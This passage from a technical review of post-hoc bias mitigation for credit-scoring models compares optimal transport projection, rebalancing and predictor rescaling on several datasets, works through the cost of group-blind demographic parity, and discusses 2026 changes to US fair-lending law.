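Franks and colleagues acknowledge that the partially repaired models are no longer optimal once the dependence on the group is removed. The table below shows how far they fall short of optimal on the lender's four rows. It gives the raw scores of the base model, the projection (with ties broken at random before the repair), and the most accurate group-blind score that achieves exact parity.

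| Applicant | Share of all applicants | Base | Projected | Best group-blind score at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, no missed payment | 48% | 3 | 2.67 | 2.2 |
| Full time, missed payment | 12% | 1 | 1.11 | 0.6 |
| Part time, no missed payment | 32% | 1 | 1.40 | 2.2 |
| Part time, missed payment | 8% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| **Wasserstein bias** | | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0 |
| **Mean squared change from base** | | 0 | 0.110 | 0.816 |

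The scores in the last column follow from parity, which requires every score to be equally common among men and women. Full-time workers with a clean record make up 64% of men and 32% of women, an excess of 32 points. Only part-time workers with a clean record have a matching excess among women, so these two rows must share a score. The two rows with a missed payment must also share a score, for the same reason. The best shared score is the average over the people in both rows, which for a clean record is (48 × 3 + 32 × 1)/80 = 2.2. The score therefore no longer depends on hours. With the group label, the barycentre repair would have reached parity with a mean squared change of 0.34.

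A mixture of the base score and the last column, with a 34% weight on the last column, has the same Wasserstein bias as the projection (0.47) but a smaller mean squared change (0.095 rather than 0.110). So a better group-blind model exists at the same level of bias. The projection doesn't produce it because its target scores can only be assigned using the group label.

In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024), Divol and Gaucher work out the general form of the best group-blind score under exact parity. "Unawareness" is their term for a predictor that cannot use the protected attribute. They show that this problem, too, is a barycentre problem in optimal transport, but with a different cost of moving people. The four-row table shows where the difference comes from. For each kind of applicant x, define

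D(x) = (share of men with x − share of women with x) / (average of the two shares).

This is positive where men are more common and negative where women are. Full-time workers with a clean record have D = (64 − 32)/48 = 2/3, and part-time workers with a clean record have D = (16 − 48)/32 = −1. Parity means pairing excess men with excess women and giving each pair a common score. Where |D| is small, the group is hard to tell from the predictors, so it takes many people to supply one unit of excess, and moving them all is expensive. The cost of moving a unit of excess from a score s to a score y is therefore (s − y)²/|D|. For a pair with base scores s and s′, the cheapest common score is

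(s/|D| + s′/|D′|) / (1/|D| + 1/|D′|).

With s = 3, s′ = 1 and the values of D above, this is (4.5 + 1)/2.5 = 2.2, as before.

Two applicants with the same base score can therefore get different scores under the best group-blind rule if one looks more typical of a group. The feature that makes them look typical need not have anything to do with repayment, so the optimal rule would generally use the magazine column from the earlier example. Divol and Gaucher recount that experiments first raised this suspicion, because fair classifiers without access to the group seemed to rely on irrelevant features correlated with it and to change the ranking of people within a group. A characterisation of the optimal group-blind classifier confirmed it in 2023. The behaviour comes from the goal itself, so a better training algorithm would not remove it.

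Divol and Gaucher also study when a single score can serve every threshold. Suppose that for each relative cost of a wrong approval and a wrong refusal, the lender finds the best group-blind classifier that satisfies parity. They prove that these classifiers are thresholds of the optimal fair score if and only if the approved sets are nested, meaning that everyone approved by a strict lender is also approved by a lenient one. If the sets are not nested, a lender who moves the threshold along one score will not get the best fair classifier at every point. Correcting the whole range of scores may therefore reduce accuracy at the threshold the lender finally chooses.

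None of this is yet a ready-made replacement for the projection. An earlier algorithm for group-blind fair regression repeatedly calls a routine that returns the best cost-sensitive classifier, and Divol and Gaucher point out that such a routine may not exist in practice. The theory is also most complete for exact parity, whereas a lender usually wants something between the base model and parity. When the group label is available, Chzhen and Schreuder's formula gives every intermediate point. Without it, mixing the base scores with the exact-parity solution, as in the four-row table, is a reasonable substitute, though the mixture is not guaranteed to be the best available.

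### Several outputs, several attributes and counterfactuals

Most recent work on the repair step keeps the group label and extends the method to problems where a simple ranking within two groups is not enough.

A model with several outputs is the hardest of these cases. If the lender predicts the probabilities of full repayment, late repayment and default, applicants can't be put in a single order, so there are no ranks to average. The barycentre still exists, but the lender has to compute it numerically, along with a map from each group's predictions to it. The lender can then mix the original and repaired outputs, much as with a single score, to set a tolerance for the remaining unfairness. Unlike with a single score, the lender also needs a rule for extending the map to new applicants, because a map computed from a sample is defined only at the sampled points and new predictions may fall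 between them.

With several protected attributes, the lender could treat every combination as its own group, but two sexes, five ethnic categories and three age bands already make 30 groups, some too small for reliable quantiles. The Python package EquiPy instead repairs the scores for one attribute at a time, for example first for sex and then for ethnicity. This also lets the lender see how much each attribute adds to the total correction.

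A related result covers decisions instead of scores. For any number of groups and classes, the lowest error rate that satisfies statistical parity is again the value of a barycentre problem, provided classifiers may use the group label and may randomise.

Counterfactual fairness is a different standard, which requires that a person's score be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to the other group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. The barycentre repair matches a woman with the man at the same rank, whereas counterfactual fairness compares her with herself as she would have been as a man. In simple cases, averaging the actual and counterfactual scores gives the analogous repair. Most earlier methods for counterfactual fairness needed the training data and a new training run, but researchers have begun to apply such corrections to finished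 models. The main weakness is that the counterfactual has to come from a causal model. The lender can estimate a rank from its own table, but it can't observe how many hours an applicant would have worked as a man.

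## The methods compared on the same base models

Franks and colleagues tested predictor rescaling, the three kinds of rebalancing and optimal transport projection on five datasets. For each dataset they trained one base model and applied every method to it, so differences between the frontiers come from the adjustments.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Protected group | Outcome to predict | Predictors | Rows | Rows in protected group | Wasserstein bias of base model |
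|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Synthetic | Synthetic | 5 | 20,000 | 10,046 | 0.1746 |
| M2 | Synthetic | Synthetic | 5 | 20,000 | 10,046 | 0.1340 |
| UCI Adult | Women | Income above $50,000 | 12 | 48,842 | 16,192 | about 0.19 (our estimate) |
| UCI Bank Marketing | Under 25, or 60 and over | Subscribes to a term deposit | 19 | 41,188 | 2,261 | 0.1903 |
| COMPAS | Black defendants | Risk class given by the COMPAS tool | 5 | 6,172 | 3,175 | 0.1709 |

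M1 and M2 are the synthetic models from the 2021 paper on predictor rescaling. In both, the true log-odds is a plain sum of the five predictors.

We estimate the gap in average score between men and women on Adult from the gap in their outcomes. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the table earn more than $50,000, a gap of about 0.19. The base model's inputs exclude sex but include a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of most married people. The gap in average score should therefore be close to 0.19.

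Bank Marketing is an odd test of fairness. The data come from a bank's phone campaign, in which about 11% of the clients subscribed. Clients aged 25 to 59 make up 95% of the table, so their average score can't be much above 0.12. Even if all the other clients, who form the protected group, scored zero, the Wasserstein bias would be only about 0.12. A bias of 0.19 therefore almost certainly means that the protected group tends to score higher than the main group, and closing the gap partly means lowering the protected group's scores. The protected group also combines the youngest clients with the oldest, who may have little in common.

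Franks and colleagues ranked the Bank Marketing predictors by how much bias each carries. Six of the top eight describe when the bank made the call, not the client: the number of people employed, a three-month interest rate, the month, a consumer price index, the change in employment and consumer confidence. Much of the age gap seems to arise because the bank called different age groups at different times. Another of the top eight is the length of the call, which nobody knows until the call is over, so a bank could not use this model to decide whom to phone.

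The COMPAS experiment has a more serious problem. Its outcome label is the COMPAS tool's rating of a defendant as low risk or as medium to high risk, rather than whether the defendant reoffended. Reoffending within two years is one of the five predictors, even though it happens after the tool has given its rating. Performance on this dataset therefore measures agreement with the tool, and a model whose AUC falls after mitigation may predict reoffending just as well as before, or better.

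### Training the base models

Franks and colleagues randomly split each dataset into equal training and test halves. They trained 100 CatBoost models with randomly drawn settings. Tree depth ranged from 3 to 8 and the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.08, with at most 1,000 trees. Among the models whose training and test losses differed by less than 10%, they kept the one with the lowest test loss. If no model met that condition, they kept the one with the smallest difference.

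The 10% rule avoids base models that have memorised their training data. The post-hoc methods learn their adjustments on the same training half, so if a base model's scores were much more accurate there than on new people, the adjustments could be based on misleading figures.

### How each method searched

Rescaling got more attempts than the other methods. A random search tried 1,150 settings. A Bayesian search started from 100 random settings and took 50 further steps for each of 21 values of ω, the weight of the bias penalty, from 0 to 10. Together they produced 2,300 candidate models per dataset, and the reported frontier combines the best models from both searches.

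Each kind of rebalancing used gradient descent, with 20 rounds of training for each of 21 values of ω. Every round produced a candidate, for a total of 420 per method. Projection needed only one new CatBoost model, which Franks and colleagues mixed with the base model in 15 proportions.

To make the measure of bias smooth enough for gradient descent, Franks and colleagues replaced the jump at each threshold with a steep logistic curve. A person with probability p normally counts as 1 if p is above the threshold t and as 0 otherwise. In the smoothed version, the person counts as

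σ(20(p − t)),

where σ is the logistic function. At a threshold of 0.6, someone with a probability of 0.65 counts as 0.73 of an approval, and someone with 0.55 counts as 0.27. With smoothed approval rates, a small change in a free parameter always produces a small change in the measured gap.

The smoothing has the same effect as adding random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, to every probability before computing the approval rates. This does little harm when the scores are spread between 0 and 1. On Bank Marketing, the average score is about 0.11 and most scores are probably lower, so noise of this size obscures much of the difference between people's scores. A steeper curve would blur the scores less, but the search would then have to evaluate the gap at more thresholds to get an accurate total. Franks and colleagues used about 130 thresholds.

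The search also squares the gap at each threshold before summing, which gives the widest gaps more weight. In the lender's table, the gap is 32 points for probability thresholds between 0.73 and 0.95 and 8 points between 0.50 and 0.73. The 8-point gap accounts for 21% of the Wasserstein bias but only 6% of the squared measure.

None of the rebalancing methods therefore directly minimised either of the bias measures Franks and colleagues used to evaluate them, and they minimised cross-entropy rather than AUC. The frontier for AUC and KS bias shows how well the resulting models rank people, but a search designed for ranking might have found better ones.

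### The rankings

The study plots its frontiers and describes their order in words. The table below ranks the methods from those descriptions, with 1 as the best and a range of ranks for methods that perform similarly.

| Method | M1 and M2 | Adult, cross-entropy and Wasserstein | Adult, AUC and KS | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport projection | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 1 | 1–5 |
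| Tree rebalancing | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 5 | 1–5 |
| Additive correction | 3–5 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 1–5 |
| Shapley rebalancing | 3–5 | 4 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 1–5 |
| Predictor rescaling | 3–5 | 5 | 5 | 2–4 | 1–5 |

On M1 and M2, the methods rank in a similar order for both pairs of measures. For Bank Marketing and COMPAS, Franks and colleagues give one overall ranking based on both pairs.

Projection is the most consistent method, since no other method clearly beats it on any dataset. Tree rebalancing does as well on the other four datasets but comes last on Bank Marketing, where it fits chance patterns in the outcome label. When the search does not use the outcome label, tree rebalancing comes almost level with projection there.

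Additive correction, Shapley rebalancing and rescaling performed almost equally well on the synthetic data. This is expected when scores are linear, and a CatBoost model trained on M1 or M2 is approximately linear. The near-tie therefore helps confirm that the searches worked, since rescaling found models by trial and error that were about as good as those from the two gradient-based methods.

Franks and colleagues attribute the better results of projection and tree rebalancing on these datasets to their larger number of free parameters. Tree rebalancing can adjust 40 combinations of trees and projection learns an entire new model, while the other three methods have one factor per predictor. In M1, for example, the predictor X₅ has nearly the same average in both groups but varies much more in group 0, so a person with X₅ = 7, well above the average of about 5, almost certainly belongs to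 group 0. A method that works with trees can correct the predictions for such people separately, whereas a single factor on X₅ changes its effect in the same proportion at every value.

Two of M2's predictors favour different groups over different parts of their range. Franks and colleagues expected this to hurt methods with one factor per predictor, meaning rescaling and possibly Shapley rebalancing. But the methods ranked in much the same order as on M1. Additive correction has the same limitation when its correction functions are straight lines, so M2 may have been equally hard for all three methods.

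On Adult, additive correction performs as well as projection on cross-entropy and Wasserstein bias, but only as well as Shapley rebalancing on AUC and KS bias. We would expect this pattern if additive correction removed some of the Wasserstein bias by squeezing the scores together without changing their ranking. A lender who sets interest rates from the score could still benefit from additive correction. The AUC and KS results, where projection and tree rebalancing do better, matter more for a lender who approves the top 30% of applicants.

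### Why rescaling may look worse than it is

Predictor rescaling comes last on Adult, but several choices in the experiment worked against it.

Most importantly, predictor rescaling adjusted only five of the twelve predictors, while additive correction and Shapley rebalancing adjusted all of them. When Franks and colleagues rescaled all twelve, the frontier became visibly worse. This can only be a failure of the search, because leaving seven of the factors at 1 reproduces every model that the five-predictor version can produce. On Bank Marketing, rescaling every predictor left the frontier about the same and put more candidates close to it at low levels of bias. The right number of predictors to rescale therefore depends on the data, and a better search method might move rescaling up the ranking.

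Franks and colleagues also used only the symmetric map, although asymmetric maps had given a better frontier on M2 in the 2021 experiments. The formula for the rescaled model omits the recalibration step of the 2021 method. The omission could change the results for cross-entropy and Wasserstein bias, but not for AUC and KS bias.

The treatment of categories on Adult is also doubtful. The two predictors with the most bias, relationship and marital status, are both categorical. To measure how much relationship status contributes to a person's score, the experiment replaces the person's category code with the average code and records how much the score changes. But the codes are arbitrary, so their average may fall between two unrelated categories, and a tree will treat it like one or the other. The correction for the most biased predictor on Adult therefore depends on a comparison with a more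 or less arbitrary category.

### How much the rankings could change

Each frontier comes from a single random split, and Franks and colleagues give no error bars when they discuss the results. We can estimate part of the uncertainty from the group sizes. Suppose an adjusted model is perfectly fair, so that its scores have the same distribution in both groups. In a test set with n₀ people in one group and n₁ in the other, it will still show a KS bias by chance. If few scores are tied, this averages about

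0.87 × √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

| Test half of | Size of each group | KS bias of a perfectly fair model | Margin of error for the gap when half are approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 or M2 | about 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.017 | ±2.0 points |
| Adult | about 16,300 and 8,100 | 0.012 | ±1.4 points |
| Bank Marketing | about 19,500 and 1,100 | 0.027 | ±3.1 points |
| COMPAS | about 1,600 and 1,100 | 0.035 | ±4.0 points |

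The margin in the last column is two standard errors. At the low-bias end of the frontier, a KS bias of 0.03 on Bank Marketing or COMPAS is hard to distinguish from zero. The tie between all five methods on COMPAS may partly reflect a lack of data. COMPAS also has only five predictors, which leaves the methods less room to differ, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Comparisons between methods are more reliable than these margins suggest, because every method is tested on the same people. If the test half has unusually high-scoring women, all the frontiers shift in a similar way. A single split doesn't measure how much the order of the methods would change with a different training half, which would produce a different base model and different adjustments. This matters most for tree rebalancing on Bank Marketing, since overfitting depends on the particular training sample.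 The training half contains only about 1,130 people from the protected group, and each step of gradient descent draws 1,024 of them to estimate the bias, so every step relies on the same few people.

Franks and colleagues also used the test half to help choose the base model out of 100, to decide when to stop adding trees in CatBoost and when to stop training the new projection model, and to select the candidates for each frontier. They then reported results on the same half, which makes those results look somewhat better than what a lender would see on new applicants.

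The effect is unlikely to be equal across methods. The frontier keeps the candidates that did best on the test half, so a method with more candidates has more chances to benefit from luck. Rescaling had 2,300 candidates, each kind of rebalancing had 420, and projection had 15. This puts projection at a disadvantage, though a limited one, because candidates from the same method resemble each other. Projection benefits from early stopping on the test half, which fits the number of trees in its new model to the people it is tested on. We think this benefit is small, since it affects only one setting and the model is trained on repaired scores instead of outcomes. Projection's lead on Bank Marketing is therefore probably real, but the order of the three methods behind it could easily change.

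A third subset of the data, used only for choosing models, would have removed both problems. All the datasets except perhaps COMPAS are large enough for this.

The three real datasets also differ in too many ways to show why a method succeeds or fails. Bank Marketing has more predictors than Adult, a much smaller protected group and rarer positive outcomes. Any of these could contribute to tree rebalancing falling from joint first to last. *FAIR-CARE* (2025), an open-source pipeline for evaluating mitigation methods, compares methods more systematically, using healthcare datasets that vary in the balance of outcomes, of protected groups and of the two combined. It scores several fairness and performance measures at once. But it aims to find the best method within each of pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, so it does not show how the methods compared here rank.

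Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the comparison. A simple experiment would be to delete women at random from Adult's training half until they make up 5.5% of it, the protected group's share in Bank Marketing, and run all five methods again. If tree rebalancing still did well, the protected group's small size would not be the main cause of its failure on Bank Marketing.

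### Neural networks trained with a bias penalty

A lender that trains its own model can build fairness in during training. To compare this approach with post-hoc mitigation, Franks and colleagues trained neural networks by gradient descent on a loss that included a penalty for bias. The networks had zero to three hidden layers, each with as many units as there were predictors. A network with no hidden layers is a logistic regression. They stopped at three layers because networks with three did worse than those with two on the Adult and Bank Marketing datasets.

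On Adult, the best of the networks predicted income much less accurately than the CatBoost base model. Reducing the networks' bias lowered their accuracy only a little, but a post-hoc method can give up some of CatBoost's accuracy and still be more accurate than the networks.

On Bank Marketing, CatBoost's advantage over the networks was smaller, and the networks had a better frontier for AUC and KS bias than additive correction, Shapley rebalancing and tree rebalancing. Franks and colleagues suggest that linear corrections may be more prone to compressing the scores, which would not help on these two measures. The networks may also have done better because they can change how they combine predictors, while the post-hoc methods have to build on what the base model learned. On COMPAS, the networks and the post-hoc methods performed similarly.

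These results are weak evidence of how well neural networks could do at their best. On Adult, a network with two hidden layers of 12 units has 325 parameters, about as many as five trees with 64 leaves each, while the base model could use up to 1,000 trees. The datasets also store categories such as occupation as arbitrary whole numbers. Trees can handle this by splitting the range several times, but a small network has difficulty with it. If the networks received the same codes, part of their deficit on Adult comes from how the data were prepared.

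CatBoost's lead on Adult fits a wider pattern. *TreeGrad-Ranker* cites recent comparisons in which boosted trees tended to outperform neural networks on larger or irregular tables. Tabular foundation models have since changed how model types compare on prediction in general, but the experiment includes none of them. Additive correction, Shapley rebalancing, rescaling and projection could all be applied to such a model, so a useful next test would be whether they rank the same when the base model is not tree-based.

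### Boosted trees trained under fairness constraints

The neural networks are the only models in the comparison that take account of fairness during training. Boosted trees can also be trained for fairness, so a lender who wants their accuracy does not have to leave bias mitigation until afterwards. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method. Cruz and colleagues note that earlier methods were either incompatible with boosted trees or took much longer to train and lost a lot of performance.

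FairGBM lets the lender set a limit on unfairness and finds the price of bias by itself, using a technique called dual ascent. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first adds a tree that reduces

loss + λ × (unfairness − limit),

where λ ≥ 0 plays the same role as ω. It then changes λ in proportion to how far the model is from the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.02 and the current gap is 0.10. With a step size of 1, λ rises by 0.08, so the next tree pays more attention to fairness. Once the gap falls below 0.02, λ starts to fall and the trees concentrate on prediction again. Counting errors has the same drawback as counting approvals, in that the total changes only in jumps, so FairGBM uses smooth substitutes for error rates.

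Cruz and colleagues report that FairGBM loses little or no predictive performance compared with ordinary boosted trees and trains about ten times faster than related methods. These results can't be compared with the frontiers of Franks and colleagues, because the two projects pursue different kinds of fairness. FairGBM constrains error rates, which depend on the outcome label. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would satisfy these constraints but violate statistical parity whenever the groups' true outcome rates differ, as they do on Adult, where 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A small loss under error-rate constraints therefore doesn't imply a small loss under statistical parity.

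Like FairGBM, exponentiated gradient reduction imposes its constraint during training. Anderson and Visweswaran used it with XGBoost and studied its effect on explanations. A lender that controls its own training can thus choose between a post-hoc adjustment and a constrained boosted-tree model, but the comparison by Franks and colleagues doesn't show which is better.

Constrained training still has the usual drawbacks of in-processing. It needs access to the training phase and a new run for every point on the frontier. For lenders who can accept both requirements, the missing experiment is to train FairGBM or a similar method on Adult and Bank Marketing at a range of limits, then measure Wasserstein and KS bias on the same test halves Franks and colleagues used.

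## What group-blindness costs, and who bears it

All the adjusted models so far score applicants without using their group label, although using it would make exact parity easy to reach. A lender could look up each applicant's sex and apply the repair by rank directly. US lenders avoid this mainly because credit law treats it as discrimination.

### What US credit law allows

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination against credit applicants based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the notice of the regulation's latest amendments, explains that a lender who directly considers a protected trait when evaluating an application typically commits disparate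 treatment, which violates the Act. Repair by rank fits that description, since it can give a man and a woman with the same original score different new scores because of their sex.

A lender may still use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The Act also permits special purpose credit programs for people who would otherwise be refused credit or get worse terms. A commercial lender could once restrict such a program to women, for example. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the 2026 amendments prohibit the use of race, colour, national origin or sex for this purpose, which removes one of the few lawful ways to use a group label openly.

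The Act also entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. A lender using a group-blind model can take these from the Shapley values of the adjusted score, whereas a lender using repair by rank would have to tell some refused men, if it answered honestly, that their sex was one of the reasons. The reasons from a group-blind model may still not be sensible, since the adjusted model might lower an applicant's score for answering an advertisement in a particular magazine.

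Lenders often do not have the group label. Regulation B limits the collection of protected information, so outside mortgage lending a firm usually has to estimate race or sex, for instance from names and addresses. These estimates can be accurate enough to measure a gap across thousands of applicants but still be wrong about many individuals.

### The rule on unintended effects

From 1977, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Each model on the frontiers in the previous sections is a candidate for such an alternative. A lender who could cut its gap by a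 third with no measurable loss of performance would have struggled to justify keeping the original model.

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the change as proposed in April 2026. The amended regulation took effect on July 21, 2026, and states that the Act does not recognise the test.

The CFPB bases this on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral practices for their effects, under statutes whose text refers to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for instance, forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race, but ECOA has no such phrase. Opponents replied that Congress wrote "on the basis of" because the Supreme Court had used those words in its first disparate-impact case, shortly before ECOA. They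 also cited a 1976 Senate report saying courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted them and two have assumed without deciding that they are valid.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in May 2026. One of them, SolasAI, sells software that searches for less discriminatory models. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case runs, and that written arguments continue until January 12, 2027. Rouzer (2026) announced the second suit in October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. As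 of December 2026, the amended rule is therefore in force, but a court could still set it aside.

Disparate-impact claims are still available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they will keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

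That argument could also be used against bias mitigation. The CFPB gave a similar reason for its change: fear of disparate-impact claims may lead lenders to consider protected traits when they design their policies. Every method covered here considers such traits, because the developer needs the group label to learn the adjustment. Orrick (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that under the final rule a neutral criterion violates ECOA only if it works as a proxy and the lender applies it with discriminatory intent. A lender who gives less weight to hours in order to approve more women has chosen that weight for its effect on the sexes, and a man who is refused might call this discriminatory intent. We think predictor rescaling and rebalancing would be easier to defend than projection, because they can give hours the same reduced weight for everyone, while projection adjusts each applicant's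 score according to how likely they are to belong to each group, given their predictors.

### The price of parity without the label

In the two-predictor example, where the groups differ only in the mean of X₁, repair using the group label requires a mean squared change of 0.25. Without the label, the simplest way to reach parity is to fix X₁ at its overall mean of 0.5, which requires a mean squared change of 1.25, five times as large. Of this, 0.25 comes from the difference between the groups and 1 from variation in X₁ within each group, which repair with the label preserves.

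A cleverer group-blind score could hardly do better. Let R be the share of the variation in the group label that the predictors explain, let p₀ and p₁ be the group shares, and let d be the difference between the groups' average scores. The smallest mean squared change that equalises the averages is

p₀p₁d² with the label, and p₀p₁d²/R without it.

The second formula comes from the group-blind correction with the smallest mean squared change, which subtracts a multiple c of P(G = 0 | x), the part of the group label that the predictors reveal. This narrows the gap by cR and produces a mean squared change of c²p₀p₁R. Closing the gap requires c = d/R, which gives the formula. In the example, R is about 0.204, so the minimum change is about 1.23. Full parity requires more than equal averages, so no group-blind score can reach it with a smaller change. Dropping X₁ reaches it with a change of 1.25.

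Group-blindness therefore requires less extra squared change when the group is easier to infer from the predictors. If the means of X₁ were 3 apart, R would be about 0.80, and equalising the averages without the group label would need only a quarter more squared change than with it.

The next table shows what happens to loans if the lender keeps a raw-score threshold of 0.5 and the base score is the true log-odds of repayment.

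| | Base model | Repair with the label | X₁ dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 0 | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate, group 1 | 36% | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants whose decision changes | – | 14% | 27% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 81% | 80% | 73% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.516 | 0.538 | 0.616 |

The lender makes the same number of loans in each column. Parity raises the default rate among approved borrowers by one to two percentage points with the label and by about eight points without it.

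A lender who accepts less than full parity loses less accuracy. Without the group label, halving the effect of X₁ gives a cross-entropy of 0.538, the same as full parity with the label, but reduces Wasserstein bias by only half as much. The ratio also varies between datasets. In the lender's four-row table, exact parity took 2.4 times as much squared change without the label as with it.

### Reordering people within a group

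Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova argued in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018) that there are problems beyond this loss of accuracy. They considered methods that see the group label during training but not when scoring people. In their example, a hiring model uses work experience, and the men in the data have more of it. The data also record hair length, which has no bearing on the job. A group-blind method that aims for parity learns to favour long hair. It then rejects some short-haired women whom the original model would have hired, and hires some long-haired men whom that model would have rejected.

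They conclude that such methods still treat the groups differently, though indirectly, and discriminate among members of the same group on irrelevant grounds. They would rather an employer or lender that wants parity use the group label openly.

Even without an irrelevant predictor, a group-blind method can lower KS bias only by reordering some people within a group, provided that every combination of predictors can occur in both groups. Creating or breaking a tie counts as reordering. If an adjusted score keeps everyone in group 1 in their original order, it must also keep the original order across both groups, because the score depends only on the predictors and every combination of them can occur in group 1. KS bias depends only on this ranking, so it does not change.

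In the two-predictor example, dropping X₁ reverses the order of 25% of pairs within each group, and halving its effect reverses 10%. Since the base score was the true log-odds, each reversal ranks the person less likely to repay above the person more likely to repay.

The reversals also explain why dropping X₁ changes almost twice as many decisions as the repair with the label. The repair takes approvals only from group 0 and gives them only to group 1. Dropping X₁ gives new approvals to 20% of group 1 but takes them away from 6.5%, which is 18% of the group 1 members whom the base model had approved. If X₁ measures hours worked and group 1 is women, the women who lose approval under this policy, which is meant to benefit women, are those who work long hours but otherwise have a slightly below-average record.

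A theorem on the most accurate group-blind classifier supports the claim that such methods rely on proxies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, give its form under statistical parity. With two equal groups and equally costly errors, it approves an applicant when

P(repays | x) + κ [P(group 1 | x) − ½] > ½,

where κ grows as the parity requirement tightens. With κ = 0.5, an applicant whose predictors suggest an 80% chance of being in group 1 gets a bonus of 0.15, whichever group they are actually in.

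US law largely rules out using the label openly, since a lender who did so for race or sex would commit disparate treatment. A group-blind method with some reordering may be the only lawful way to reduce the gap. Lenders can also limit the damage by keeping irrelevant features out of the correction. Rescaling and Shapley rebalancing ignore hair length if the base model does, and a lender can restrict additive correction to features the base model uses. For projection, the lender has to remove irrelevant columns before training the new model. These safeguards don't help the women with long hours, because hours help predict repayment.

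### Group-specific thresholds

The simplest method that uses the group label keeps the scores unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. In the two-predictor example, thresholds of 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1 approve half of each group. The repair by rank makes exactly the same decisions with a common threshold of 0.5.

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2024) compared group-specific thresholds, randomised where necessary, with more elaborate methods. They evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets, using equalised odds as the fairness criterion. No other method they could feasibly evaluate achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

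Cruz and Hardt trace many earlier claims to the contrary to two mistakes. Some studies compared methods built on different base models, so a better base model looked like a better mitigation method. Others compared methods that had reached different levels of fairness. Cruz and Hardt corrected for both with what they call unprocessing, which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses new group thresholds to make it as accurate as possible. They could then compare the underlying models before applying any fairness constraint.

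Franks and colleagues avoided the first mistake when comparing their post-hoc methods, because those methods share a base model. But they did not include group-specific thresholds, so their comparison does not show how much accuracy the group-blind methods lose on real data. Cruz and Hardt's result does not show this either, because it concerns error rates instead of statistical parity. Adding a line for group-wise repair to the charts for Adult and Bank Marketing would be easy and would measure the loss.

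Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene*, found a similar advantage for post-processing when the training data are artificial records made under differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data can have only a limited effect on what is released. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. If a firm's compliance office holds group labels that it may not share, the office could give developers artificial records made this way. Any mitigation method that uses only those records keeps the guarantee.

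Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared models trained on real and artificial data, each with and without mitigation, using four datasets (including Adult and COMPAS), three types of classifier and two programs for generating the artificial records. The noise added for privacy could reduce both accuracy and fairness, and mitigation recovered part of the lost fairness. Two post-processing methods, equalised odds and reject option classification, tended to give the best compromises. Reject option classification changes decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group when the model is uncertain. Reweighting the training data reliably reduced bias but often lowered accuracy. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which works during training, kept more accuracy but reduced bias less.

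Both successful post-processing methods need the group label for each decision. The benchmark did not include predictor rescaling, rebalancing or optimal transport projection, so it provides little evidence about post-processing that a US lender could use.

### Who gains and who loses

Bias mitigation can narrow the gap between two groups by helping the worse-off group, by harming the better-off group, or both. It can also narrow the gap while harming both groups, as long as it harms the better-off group more. Researchers call this levelling down and have found it in image and language tasks.

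Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked for levelling down by applying eight mitigation methods to 44 tabular tasks, built from five datasets and four types of model. The datasets covered income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care. For each group they measured the approval rate and the true positive rate, which is the approval rate among people whose true outcome was favourable. The table shows how often changes in these rates were both statistically significant and large, with ranges across the methods.

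| | Large gain for the disadvantaged group | Large loss for the advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks | 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks |
| True positive rate | 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks | 25.0% to 62.5% of tasks |

These results show a transfer from one group to the other instead of levelling down. Where fairness improved more, the disadvantaged group gained more and the advantaged group lost more. The eight methods included none of the three kinds covered here. One of them, FairMask, is somewhat like projection because it predicts each person's protected attribute from their other data and replaces the recorded value with the prediction.

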